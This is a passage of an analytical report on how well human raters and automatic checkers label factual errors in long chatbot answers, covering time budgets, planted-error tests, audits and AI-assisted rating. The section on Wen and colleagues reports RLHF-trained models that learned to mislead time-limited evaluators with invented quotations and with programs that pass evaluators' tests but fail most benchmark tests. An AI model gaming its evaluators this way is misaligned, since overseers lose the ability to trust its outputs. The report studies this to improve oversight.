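The samples are small (109 English claims and 71 in each of the other languages), so the 75.7% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The results also measure agreement, not accuracy. But a newer model evidently doesn't remove the disagreements that made SAFE's results hard to interpret.

### How OpenAI tests its factuality grader

Developers now use automatic checkers to measure the factual accuracy of their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's testing and safety, describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to prompts like those of real ChatGPT users. To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than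 the people did.

This resembles Google DeepMind's argument for SAFE, with a similar agreement rate and review of the disagreements. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the disagreements the grader got right, so nobody can calculate how much more often it was right than the people were. OpenAI also doesn't report how many claims the people assessed, what qualifications they had or how long they spent on each claim.

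The 25% disagreement is large compared with the error rates OpenAI reports. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of incorrect claims ranges from 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model to 12.9% for GPT-4o. Suppose the claims in the test had the same error rate as GPT-4o's answers. Even if people had accepted every claim the grader rejected, that would explain only 12.9 points of the disagreement. At least 12 more points would have to come from claims that the grader accepted and people rejected (our calculation).

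That would be odd if the grader was the one finding more errors. Perhaps the test claims included an unusually large share of suspected errors, or people wrongly rejected many true claims. Either would fit OpenAI's account. If the test set was full of difficult claims, the grader and people may agree much more often on ordinary ones. But if people were unreliable, their labels are a weak test of the grader.

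The comparisons between models are easier to trust than the error rates themselves. The reasoning model's error rate was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3, which had 12.7% of its claims marked as incorrect. If the grader missed a third of each model's errors, both measured rates would be too low, but the ratio between them would not change. The comparison could still be biased if the grader missed a larger share of one model's errors, for example because newer models make subtler mistakes.

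For tests on LongFact and on biographies, OpenAI used a process that resembles SAFE but has fewer steps. The model o3 lists the factual claims relevant to the request. Another copy of o3 receives these claims in groups of ten, with the original question and answer, and uses a browsing tool to mark each one as true, false or unsure. The checker has the full answer, so it doesn't have to rely on a rewritten version of each claim, and the browsing tool lets it open a page when a snippet isn't enough. The 75% agreement rate is for the grader used on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI reports no similar comparison with people for the LongFact and biography grader.

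### Professional fact-checkers

No one seems to have published a test yet in which an automatic checker and newsroom fact-checkers work on the same long answers, each with their usual sources and enough time. Such a test is needed to address Marcus's objection.

The closest comparison is from Niwa and colleagues, who tested six language models against three professional annotators' labels on claims about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so a good average score can hide mistakes in the part of the answer that readers care about most. The models also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in a long page or choose among several pages. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to select the source.

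The annotators had to do that part of the job too, as each claim came with up to ten pages. But their labels were the standard of correctness, so a model that found evidence all three had missed would be marked wrong, and the test can't show a model outperforming them. Niwa and colleagues also found that all four open models became less accurate when they received the surrounding question and answer. This context should make a claim easier to interpret, and a human annotator would normally want it.

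Political claims seem to be especially hard for automatic checkers. According to *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers (2026)*, a 2025 study by DeVerna and colleagues found that language models with web search and step-by-step reasoning still struggled to verify such claims reliably unless someone had selected the relevant background material. Collecting that material is a large part of a fact-checker's work, so people still have to do the slowest step if a model depends on it. Newer models may do better.

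Web search can also distort these tests, because a fact-checker may already have published a verdict on the claim. An automatic checker that finds the article can copy the verdict without weighing any evidence. Niwa and colleagues excluded two Japanese fact-checking sites from their sources for this reason. Claims in a new chatbot answer seldom have a published verdict, so a checker that scored well by finding fact-checks could do much worse on the answers developers need to label.

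## What do raters' time budgets do to the accuracy of their labels?

Many raters have a time budget for each task, which limits how long they may spend on it or how long they get paid for. The budgets they describe are often a few minutes, in which they can check a handful of claims in a long answer, or sometimes none. The main experiment with timed evaluators kept its limits fixed, so it can't show what a longer budget would have achieved. A simple model gives a rough estimate of that, and tests with planted errors show where the model is wrong.

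### The budgets that raters describe

The shortest reported time budgets date from Google's development of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Contractors had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises a report by Insider. Some raters told Insider that they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

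In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that contractors assessing Bard's answers had deadlines as short as three minutes (Alba, 2023, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*). The story draws on internal documents and interviews with six contract workers, who assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour.

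The instructions also limited checking. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but only by using their own knowledge or a quick web search. A passage on rating helpfulness read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One sample answer, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error in context. A rater could therefore follow the instructions and still give a good score to an answer containing a false claim.

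Two months later, Ed Stackhouse, who had rated Google products for ten years, gave a similar figure. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he described getting two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to verify. Raters could hand back a task if the time was too short. But according to Stackhouse, an automated system locked them out of their accounts if they handed back too many or worked too slowly, and they could lose days or weeks of paid work.

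The more recent *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for many employers and did many kinds of data work. About 69% had to meet an average time set for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason.

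Two people in the study described five-minute time budgets. One checked facts all day for a Google project, through a subcontractor of the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. The other had worked for Outlier, a platform that recruits people to train AI models, and recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Some other Outlier tasks allowed an hour or two, but workers got nothing if the timer ran out before they finished.

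A rater for another contractor, Telus, said that pay stopped at the estimated time even if the task took longer. At $14 an hour, someone who spent ten minutes on a task estimated at five would in effect earn $7 an hour (our calculation). Under such a rule, raters who go over the time budget to check more claims aren't paid for the extra time.

Raters can also check less in the same time when they don't know the subject. Gemini's raters could once skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) describes new instructions to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a later Guardian investigation in which raters with no special expertise had to verify answers about astrophysics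 and medicine. One rater described pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

Google disputes parts of this picture. It told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It also said that ratings don't directly affect its models' output, that it has other ways to improve accuracy, and that no AI system flags raters for exceeding time targets. In 2024 it said that ratings, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. Google says that its suppliers employ the raters and set their hours and tasks. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports much the same answer from Google about GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary with about 1,400 raters on Google work.

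None of these replies gives a different figure for the time allowed, but the budgets are still workers' accounts of particular projects. The survey's organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, so dissatisfied people may be overrepresented. Google's point about tone also matters, because three minutes may be plenty for judging whether an answer sounds friendly, and such a rating does no harm if the company never treats it as evidence of accuracy. If Google uses the ratings only to measure its models, mistakes in the ratings would distort its view of the models but not directly change them.

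Other preference data comes from people who had more time or no time limit. OpenAI's contractors spent about ten minutes on each pair of answers for WebGPT. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two models' answers, and developers have used the votes to train and rank models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that crowdsourced votes like these often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on the task. Volunteers who vote that quickly may check no more than contractors on a timer do.

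### How many claims fit into a budget

Suppose a rater has a budget of T minutes, needs r minutes to read the answer and takes t minutes to check each claim. The number of claims the rater can check, k, is

k = (T − r) / t

rounded down to a whole number. If the answer contains n claims, of which m are false, and the rater picks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false claim is

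P(at least one) = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k claims come from the n − m true ones.

Take an answer of 500 words. At 7 claims per 100 words it has 35 claims, and at the error rate that Zhao and colleagues found for biographies of that length, about three would lack support. For simplicity, assume that those three are false. Reading takes about two minutes at 250 words a minute. If each check takes three minutes, a 15-minute budget leaves time for four claims. The chance that all four are true is

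(32/35) × (31/34) × (30/33) × (29/32) ≈ 0.69

so the rater has a 31% chance of meeting any of the three errors. If each check takes only 30 seconds, the same budget covers 26 claims and the chance rises to 99%.

The table gives our calculations for other budgets. Three minutes per claim is the speed of Niwa and colleagues' annotators, who were given web pages collected in advance. Thirty seconds is within the range for Min and colleagues' freelancers, who checked biographies against Wikipedia alone.

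| Time budget | Claims checked at 3 minutes each | Chance of meeting a false claim | Claims checked at 30 seconds each | Chance of meeting a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0% | 2 | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 9% | 6 | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 17% | 16 | 85% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 31% | 26 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 60% | All 35 | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 19 | 91% | All 35 | 100% |

The accuracy of labels depends as much on how quickly raters can check the facts as on their time budget. Ten minutes is reasonable for a biography with a good Wikipedia article, but too short for an answer about state law. A company that sets the same time limit for every subject will get much better labels on some than on others.

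At three minutes per claim, a rater needs about 23 minutes for a 50% chance of encountering one of the errors, and 107 minutes to check the whole answer. The table omits the one-minute budget reported for Bard because it would run out halfway through the first reading.

Finding one error shows that an answer isn't fully accurate, but not how accurate it is. On average, a rater who checks a given share of the claims finds the same share of the errors. If an answer has 35 claims and three are wrong, a rater who checks four claims will find 0.34 errors on average. A rater who checks 26 will find all three errors only 40% of the time.

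As models improve, raters with a fixed time budget would also find an error in a smaller share of the flawed answers, although fewer answers would be flawed. If the answer had one false claim instead of three, a rater who checked four of its 35 claims would have an 11% chance (4/35) of checking the false one. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5's reasoning model, an answer with 35 claims would have one or two errors.

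### From missed errors to wrong preference labels

Raters usually compare two answers, which doubles the reading and leaves less time to check each one. Suppose two equally well-written answers each contain 30 claims, with one false claim in the first and three in the second. The first answer should win. A rater checks three random claims in each answer, judges each one correctly, and prefers the answer where they found fewer errors.

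The rater finds the false claim in the first answer 10% of the time and at least one of the false claims in the second 28% of the time. In 65% of cases, the rater finds nothing wrong with either answer. Across all combinations, the checks favour the better answer 25% of the time, the worse answer 7% of the time, and neither 67% of the time (figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding). If the rater tosses a coin whenever the checks don't decide, the label is right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone.

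The six checks take 18 minutes at three minutes each, and reading both answers adds another three or four minutes. The next table shows our calculations for other numbers of checks.

| Claims checked in each answer | Checking time at 3 minutes per claim | Checks favour the better answer | Checks favour the worse answer | Checks favour neither | Label is right, with coin tosses for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
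| 1 | 6 minutes | 10% | 3% | 87% | 53% |
| 3 | 18 minutes | 25% | 7% | 67% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 56% | 9% | 34% | 73% |
| 15 | 1.5 hours | 69% | 6% | 25% | 82% |
| 30 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A few extra checks can raise the share of pairs in which the checks favour the worse answer from 3% to 9%, though the share falls with further checks. The rise occurs because a rater sometimes finds the only error in the better answer and none of the three in the worse one. Reviewing the rater's work might not reveal the mistake, since the rater did nothing wrong and has evidence for the verdict.

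### Suspicious claims and mistaken checks

Real raters use judgment to choose claims rather than picking them at random. An experienced rater might skip a famous actor's birthplace and check a suspiciously exact percentage. Suppose the rater of the 500-word answer could narrow the 35 claims to 12 doubtful ones that still included all three errors. Checking four of those would then find at least one error 75% of the time, up from 31%. In the comparison, narrowing each answer from 30 claims to 10 would raise the share of correct labels from 59% to 73%, as much as checking ten random claims in each. These are our own calculations and still assume perfect checks.

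Comparing two answers also provides clues that a single answer doesn't. If one answer gives a building eight storeys and the other gives it nine, at least one must be wrong, and the rater knows to spend time checking that fact. This works only for facts that both answers mention.

A rater who starts at the top and checks until time runs out will tend to find fewer errors than one who picks claims at random, because the early claims are usually where errors are least common. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, about 3% of the facts in the first sentence lacked support, compared with about 9% later on. Choosing the claims that look suspicious doesn't help either when false claims look as plausible as true ones.

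Raters also make mistakes when they check. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, checking all 32 true claims in the 500-word answer produces at least one false alarm 81% of the time:

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The rater would raise 1.6 false alarms on average. An answer with no errors in its 35 claims would have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. Whether the rater found an error would then be a poor test, because a thorough rater would report one in most answers, good or bad. The number of errors reported would still be informative, since it would be higher on average for the flawed answer.

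False alarms also make preference labels less accurate. In the comparison with three random checks per answer, suppose the rater catches 70% of the false claims checked and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. The checks still point to the better answer 25% of the time, because false alarms about the worse answer offset the errors missed there. But they point to the worse answer 14% of the time, twice as often as before, and only 56% of the labels are right (our calculation).

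More time lets raters do more checks but doesn't make each check reliable. The PhD students in Huang and colleagues' study could stop and resume as they liked, but still accepted many of the planted errors they examined.

### A test with planted errors

Findeis and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Cambridge, tested people on a task much like the comparison above. In their July 2025 study, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. It was told to write five sentences for 80 of the prompts and eight for the rest. The researchers then added one to three errors, such as wrong names, dates or numbers, to one answer in each pair, trying not to change its style. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

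Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they chose an answer, they picked the one without planted errors 76.8% of the time. By our calculations, they were right in about 63% of all judgments and wrong in about 19%, and they would be right 72% of the time if ties were broken at random.

Annotators chose the wrong answer in 19% of pairs, which is hard to explain if they relied only on accurate checks. The better answer had few or no errors, so checking its claims correctly should almost never have counted against it. The annotators must sometimes have guessed, judged by something other than accuracy, rejected a true claim, or found a real error that the researchers had missed. If all the wrong choices were unlucky guesses, there should be about as many lucky ones. Annotators would then have guessed on 38% of the pairs and found a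 planted error in only 44%.

If a five-sentence answer makes about two claims per sentence, and two of those ten claims are planted errors, a rater who checked two claims at random would find at least one error 38% of the time. A rater who checked three would do so 53% of the time, so 44% is about what such light checking would produce. The paper doesn't report a time limit or how long the annotators took, so this comparison doesn't show how many claims they checked. Findeis and colleagues mention time limits and fatigue as plausible reasons for the result, but they didn't test either.

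In the model with three perfect checks per answer, the checks decide only a third of the pairs and leave the rest tied. The rater is right on 78% of the decided pairs, slightly above the annotators' 76.8%. A study that reported the 78% without the ties would make very limited checking look reasonably accurate.

The best AI judges did slightly better than the annotators, but a basic one did much worse. With a simple instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE raised this to 81%. Longer instructions, which included asking GPT-4o to write its own answer first, brought it to 78% without any search, and adding the tool to that version raised it only to 80%.

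With 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the best judges' lead over the annotators could be due to chance. But the annotators' 76.8% is slightly inflated, because they could call a tie on pairs they found difficult.

The task may also have been easier than ordinary rating work. The same model wrote both answers with little randomness, so they were often similar and a changed date might stand out. In ordinary preference data, the two answers may cover different facts, and both may contain errors.

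### When style decides

The models above assume that raters pick at random when checking doesn't settle which of two answers is better. Human raters have read both answers and are more likely to pick the one that seems better, so the effect of a short time budget depends on what makes an answer seem better.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to judge chatbot-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt had much smaller effects.

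The raters may have noticed the factual errors and not cared much about them, so this alone doesn't prove that they missed them. A second experiment separated these explanations by varying the tone of the texts. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves as a standard of comparison.

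The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. The crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with the models' usual tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual statements that could be wrong, so the hesitant tone apparently made the crowd workers suspect errors that weren't there.

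Workers' impressions of the whole text also affected their error labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some workers a text written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less true, yet the workers marked it as less factual. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of a text and then let it guide how they judge errors.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), which could be partly because better answers sound more confident. The researchers supplied the expert labels themselves, knowing what they were testing. They didn't vary how much time workers had, so the experiment shows that tone can distort factuality labels, but not that having less time makes the distortion worse. It probably does, since a rater who has looked up a date has less need to rely on the sentence's tone.

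The comparison of two 30-claim answers shows how this could affect training. Suppose one answer in each pair is better written, writing quality is unrelated to accuracy, and raters choose the better-written answer whenever three perfect checks per answer don't show which is more accurate. The labels are still right 59% of the time overall, but raters choose the better-written answer 84% of the time (our calculation).

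The mistakes are no longer random, either. When the more accurate answer is also the better written, it wins 93% of the time, and when it is the worse written, it wins only 25% of the time. If the reward model adds a points for having one false claim instead of three, and s points for better writing, the standard formula for preference labels gives

σ(a + s) = 0.93 and σ(a − s) = 0.25

which means that a is about 0.7 and s about 1.8. The reward model would learn to value better writing about two and a half times as much as avoiding two false claims, even though every check was correct and no rater deliberately ignored accuracy.

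Raters' random guesses average out over thousands of pairs, so a reward model can learn a weak preference for accuracy from very noisy labels. But collecting more labels would not remove the effect of their shared preference for confident prose, because the reward model would only learn that preference more precisely.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF and had people with limited time judge their outputs before and after the training. Neither task involved checking long answers on the web, but in both, the evaluators had too little time for a thorough check.

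For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and on average they used all three. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and we estimate that reading one at 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes. So the evaluators had to skim or search the passage, guided by the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

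For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program on them.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgments from people who had evaluated arguments with no time limit and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the table, the error rate is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

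| Task | Source of the reward | Time limit | Error rate before and after RLHF | False approval rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Untimed human judgments | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Even before RLHF, the readers were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. After the models were trained on the untimed judgments, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The models had barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

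The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the rise in error rates. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people didn't cause the rise either.

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing evidence than the earlier model did. In one example, about funding for open-access journals, the earlier model gave a loose general argument for the wrong answer. The trained model invented quotations with figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. Someone with time to search the passage could have found that the quotations weren't there. But the model also picked out real quotations that seemed to support a wrong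 answer, and those are harder to catch even with the passage at hand.

Wen and colleagues kept the limits at three and ten minutes throughout, so their study doesn't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented. One comparison suggests that the time limit on the original labels isn't the only cause. The error rate rose by about 16 percentage points when the reward was based on labels from people who had no time limit, and by about 7 when it was based on Chatbot Arena votes. The two sets of labels also differed in other ways, so this doesn't mean that untimed labels are worse, but unlimited time did not make them safe to train on.

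The programming result is closer to the problem of partial checking. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark averaged 34 per problem. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

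In the coverage model, every claim is equally likely to be wrong. That is reasonable for an AI model that has never had feedback from raters, but training on partial checks can leave the remaining errors in claims that raters don't check. A time budget that once gave a 31% chance of encountering an error could then give a much lower chance. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of success, which for programs meant passing every test. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled the evaluators far less often.

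## Can human time be saved without losing accuracy?

Human time can be saved without losing accuracy, but how much depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know a model's average error rate can get a good estimate by having people check a small random sample of claims. Finding the errors in one particular answer takes much more work, because any unchecked claim could be false. Automatic checkers can do part of that work, but people sometimes copy the checkers' mistakes.

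### Checking fewer claims

Suppose a developer has 400 long answers with 35 claims each. At three minutes per claim, checking all 14,000 would take 700 hours. Checking one randomly chosen claim from each answer would take 20 hours, plus the time to split the answers into claims, which a language model can do. The share of those 400 claims that is supported is an unbiased estimate of the model's factual precision. If the true figure is 91%, the estimate will usually be within 3 points of it (our calculation, which assumes annotators make no mistakes). Checking ten claims from each of 40 answers would take just as long but would usually give a less precise estimate, because some answers contain many errors and others contain none.

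Random sampling is much less useful for confirming that a single answer has no errors, because a few checks can easily miss one. If one of an answer's 35 claims is false, annotators would need to check 34 claims to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

When the aim is to find errors, annotators can do better by choosing claims according to their importance and risk. For research reports, Huang and colleagues used an importance scale from 1 (the claim is irrelevant) to 5 (the report's argument would collapse without it) and set a quota for each level. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, a claim is more likely to be selected if an automatic checker rejected it or gave an uncertain result.

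In an invented example, a report has 100 claims, and a checker flags 20 of them. Half of the flagged claims are false, as are 4 of the other 80, so the report contains 14 errors. Annotators who check 40 claims at random will find 5.6 errors on average. If they instead check all 20 flagged claims and a random 20 of the others, they will find 11 on average.

Annotators will still miss three of the four errors that the checker didn't flag. The sample's error rate is also 11/40, or 27.5%, when the true rate is 14%. Annotators can correct this by counting each unflagged claim in the sample four times, since it represents four claims in the report. But this works only if every claim had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes this condition for a related family of methods. If the quota for level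 1 is zero, annotators can't estimate how accurate the least important claims are.

### Auditing a checker's evidence

Experts can also label the claims themselves first, then review a checker's work. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, PhD students did this review in three rounds. Where the checker disagreed with the current label, a student read its verdict and reasons, and changed the label only if the checker's case was stronger. The students knew that the checkers made mistakes, but not how often. The checker was SmolAgents in the first round, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 in the second, and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 in the third.

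| Round | Claims that needed expert work | Share of total expert time | Time per claim, compared with the first labels (calc.) | Accuracy on hidden test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 621 | 65.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 55% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 30% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 30% | 90.9% |

The three audits took 34.5% of the experts' time. They increased the work by about half over the original labelling, whereas having a second expert label every claim would have doubled it. The first audit raised accuracy the most, by about 20 points for 32% more time (our calculation).

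Reviewing only some of the disagreements would save more time but lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues replayed the three rounds as though the students had reviewed a random share of the disagreements and left the other labels alone. Final accuracy was 89.5% with three quarters of the disagreements reviewed, 85.3% with half and 76.2% with a quarter. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that required an AI model to approve each change as well. By our calculation, the final labels were then right on one fewer hidden claim.

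In the first audit, the checker led students to correct their labels on 22.4% of the hidden test claims and misled them on 2.8%. The second figure understates the risk, because the checker could only mislead students about claims they had originally labelled correctly. We calculate that it was wrong about 23 such claims, and students switched to the wrong label on four of them (17%). They accepted 32 of the checker's 40 valid corrections. On another 16 claims, the student and the checker were both wrong. The audit fixed none of these because reviewing disagreements can't reveal shared mistakes, although a better checker may dispute those labels later.

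The students also saw the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement may have come from taking another look. Measuring this would have required a second group that rechecked its labels without a checker's help. Students could also have improved by copying a good checker, but that can't explain the whole gain in the first audit, because they finished it with 80.4% while the checker itself scored about 73%. The later checkers were stronger, so copying could account for more of the improvement in those rounds.

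Huang and colleagues also had the checkers audit each other. Every pairing was more accurate than the audited checker alone. The researchers plan to rely mainly on these automatic audits for future updates to the dataset, and to have experts recheck it once the updates have changed more than 5% of its labels.

### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

AI help can make raters much faster, but they tend to accept its mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowd workers, who checked claims based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. Each group of 16 workers saw a different kind of help, or none.

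| What workers saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 69% (calc.) | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 77% (calc.) | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

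Workers who read ChatGPT's explanation were as accurate as those who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than workers with no help. Giving workers both the explanation and the passages removed the time saving and only partly reduced this loss of accuracy.

A better AI model would not necessarily make this kind of help worthwhile. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time. If they had been right 95% of the time and workers had trusted them as much, we calculate that workers would have scored 84% with the explanations and 78% with the passages, both well below the model's own 95%. The main reason to involve people would then be to catch the 5% of cases the model gets wrong, and showing them its verdict makes them worse at that.

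Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI checker's output help people judge sentences from Gemini's answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The checker searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of raters saw different combinations of these. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and raters shown search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No version that included the checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence brought a statistically significant improvement.

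The quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence may still be useful when the checker's conclusion from it is wrong.

Showing people arguments for and against a claim has had mixed results. In Si and colleagues' test, it reduced workers' trust in wrong explanations, but also in correct ones. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in all-time wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's source text ranked him fifth, but ChatGPT still wrote in its argument for the claim that he was third, and some workers believed it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw two opposing arguments did about as well as raters without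 help.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer looked more promising in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. By our calculation, they accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the differences could be due to chance. Unlike fact-checkers, the participants also couldn't look anything up.

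### Sending people only the doubtful claims

A checker saves the most time when people don't have to look at every claim. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. If the score was 62% or lower, human raters decided the verdict instead.

Only 280 sentences fell below this threshold, so people had 85% less work (our calculation). The combined labels were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. When the raters also saw search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

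By our calculation, the final labels contained about 170 errors, and around 125 of them were confident mistakes by the checker in sentences that the raters never saw. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

Help that works for beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve. In a later round of the study, raters from the same pool were more practiced, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate than they were with no help.

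The benefit of dividing the work also largely disappeared in a broader follow-up from October 2026, which Jain helped to lead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on eight datasets, covering factual questions as well as tasks such as spotting deception by AI systems. People were right and the AI model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so choosing the right source each time would have improved accuracy substantially. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for choosing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone, because the confidence scores didn't separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers well enough.

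People were also worse at correcting the model when they had AI help. On questions the model got wrong, the majority answer of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help, but 20.6% of the time when raters saw three possible answers with short reasons. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with this help. The model that produced the suggestions had no web search, so this was a test of poor factual help. Shi and colleagues also caution that the comparisons don't prove that the help caused the differences.

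### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

A developer who needs an average error rate can have a checker label every claim and use a human sample to correct the result. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this is attractive. A small human sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while a large set of machine labels gives a precise estimate that may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The basic formula, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), amounts to:

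corrected share = checker's average over all claims + average of (human label − checker's label) on a random subset

Each label is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. Suppose a checker marks 70% of 10,000 claims as supported, and people then label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000. They accept 26 claims that the checker rejected and reject 4 that it accepted. Their labels are therefore higher than the checker's by an average of (26 − 4)/200, or 0.11, so the corrected share of supported claims is 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81, or 81%.

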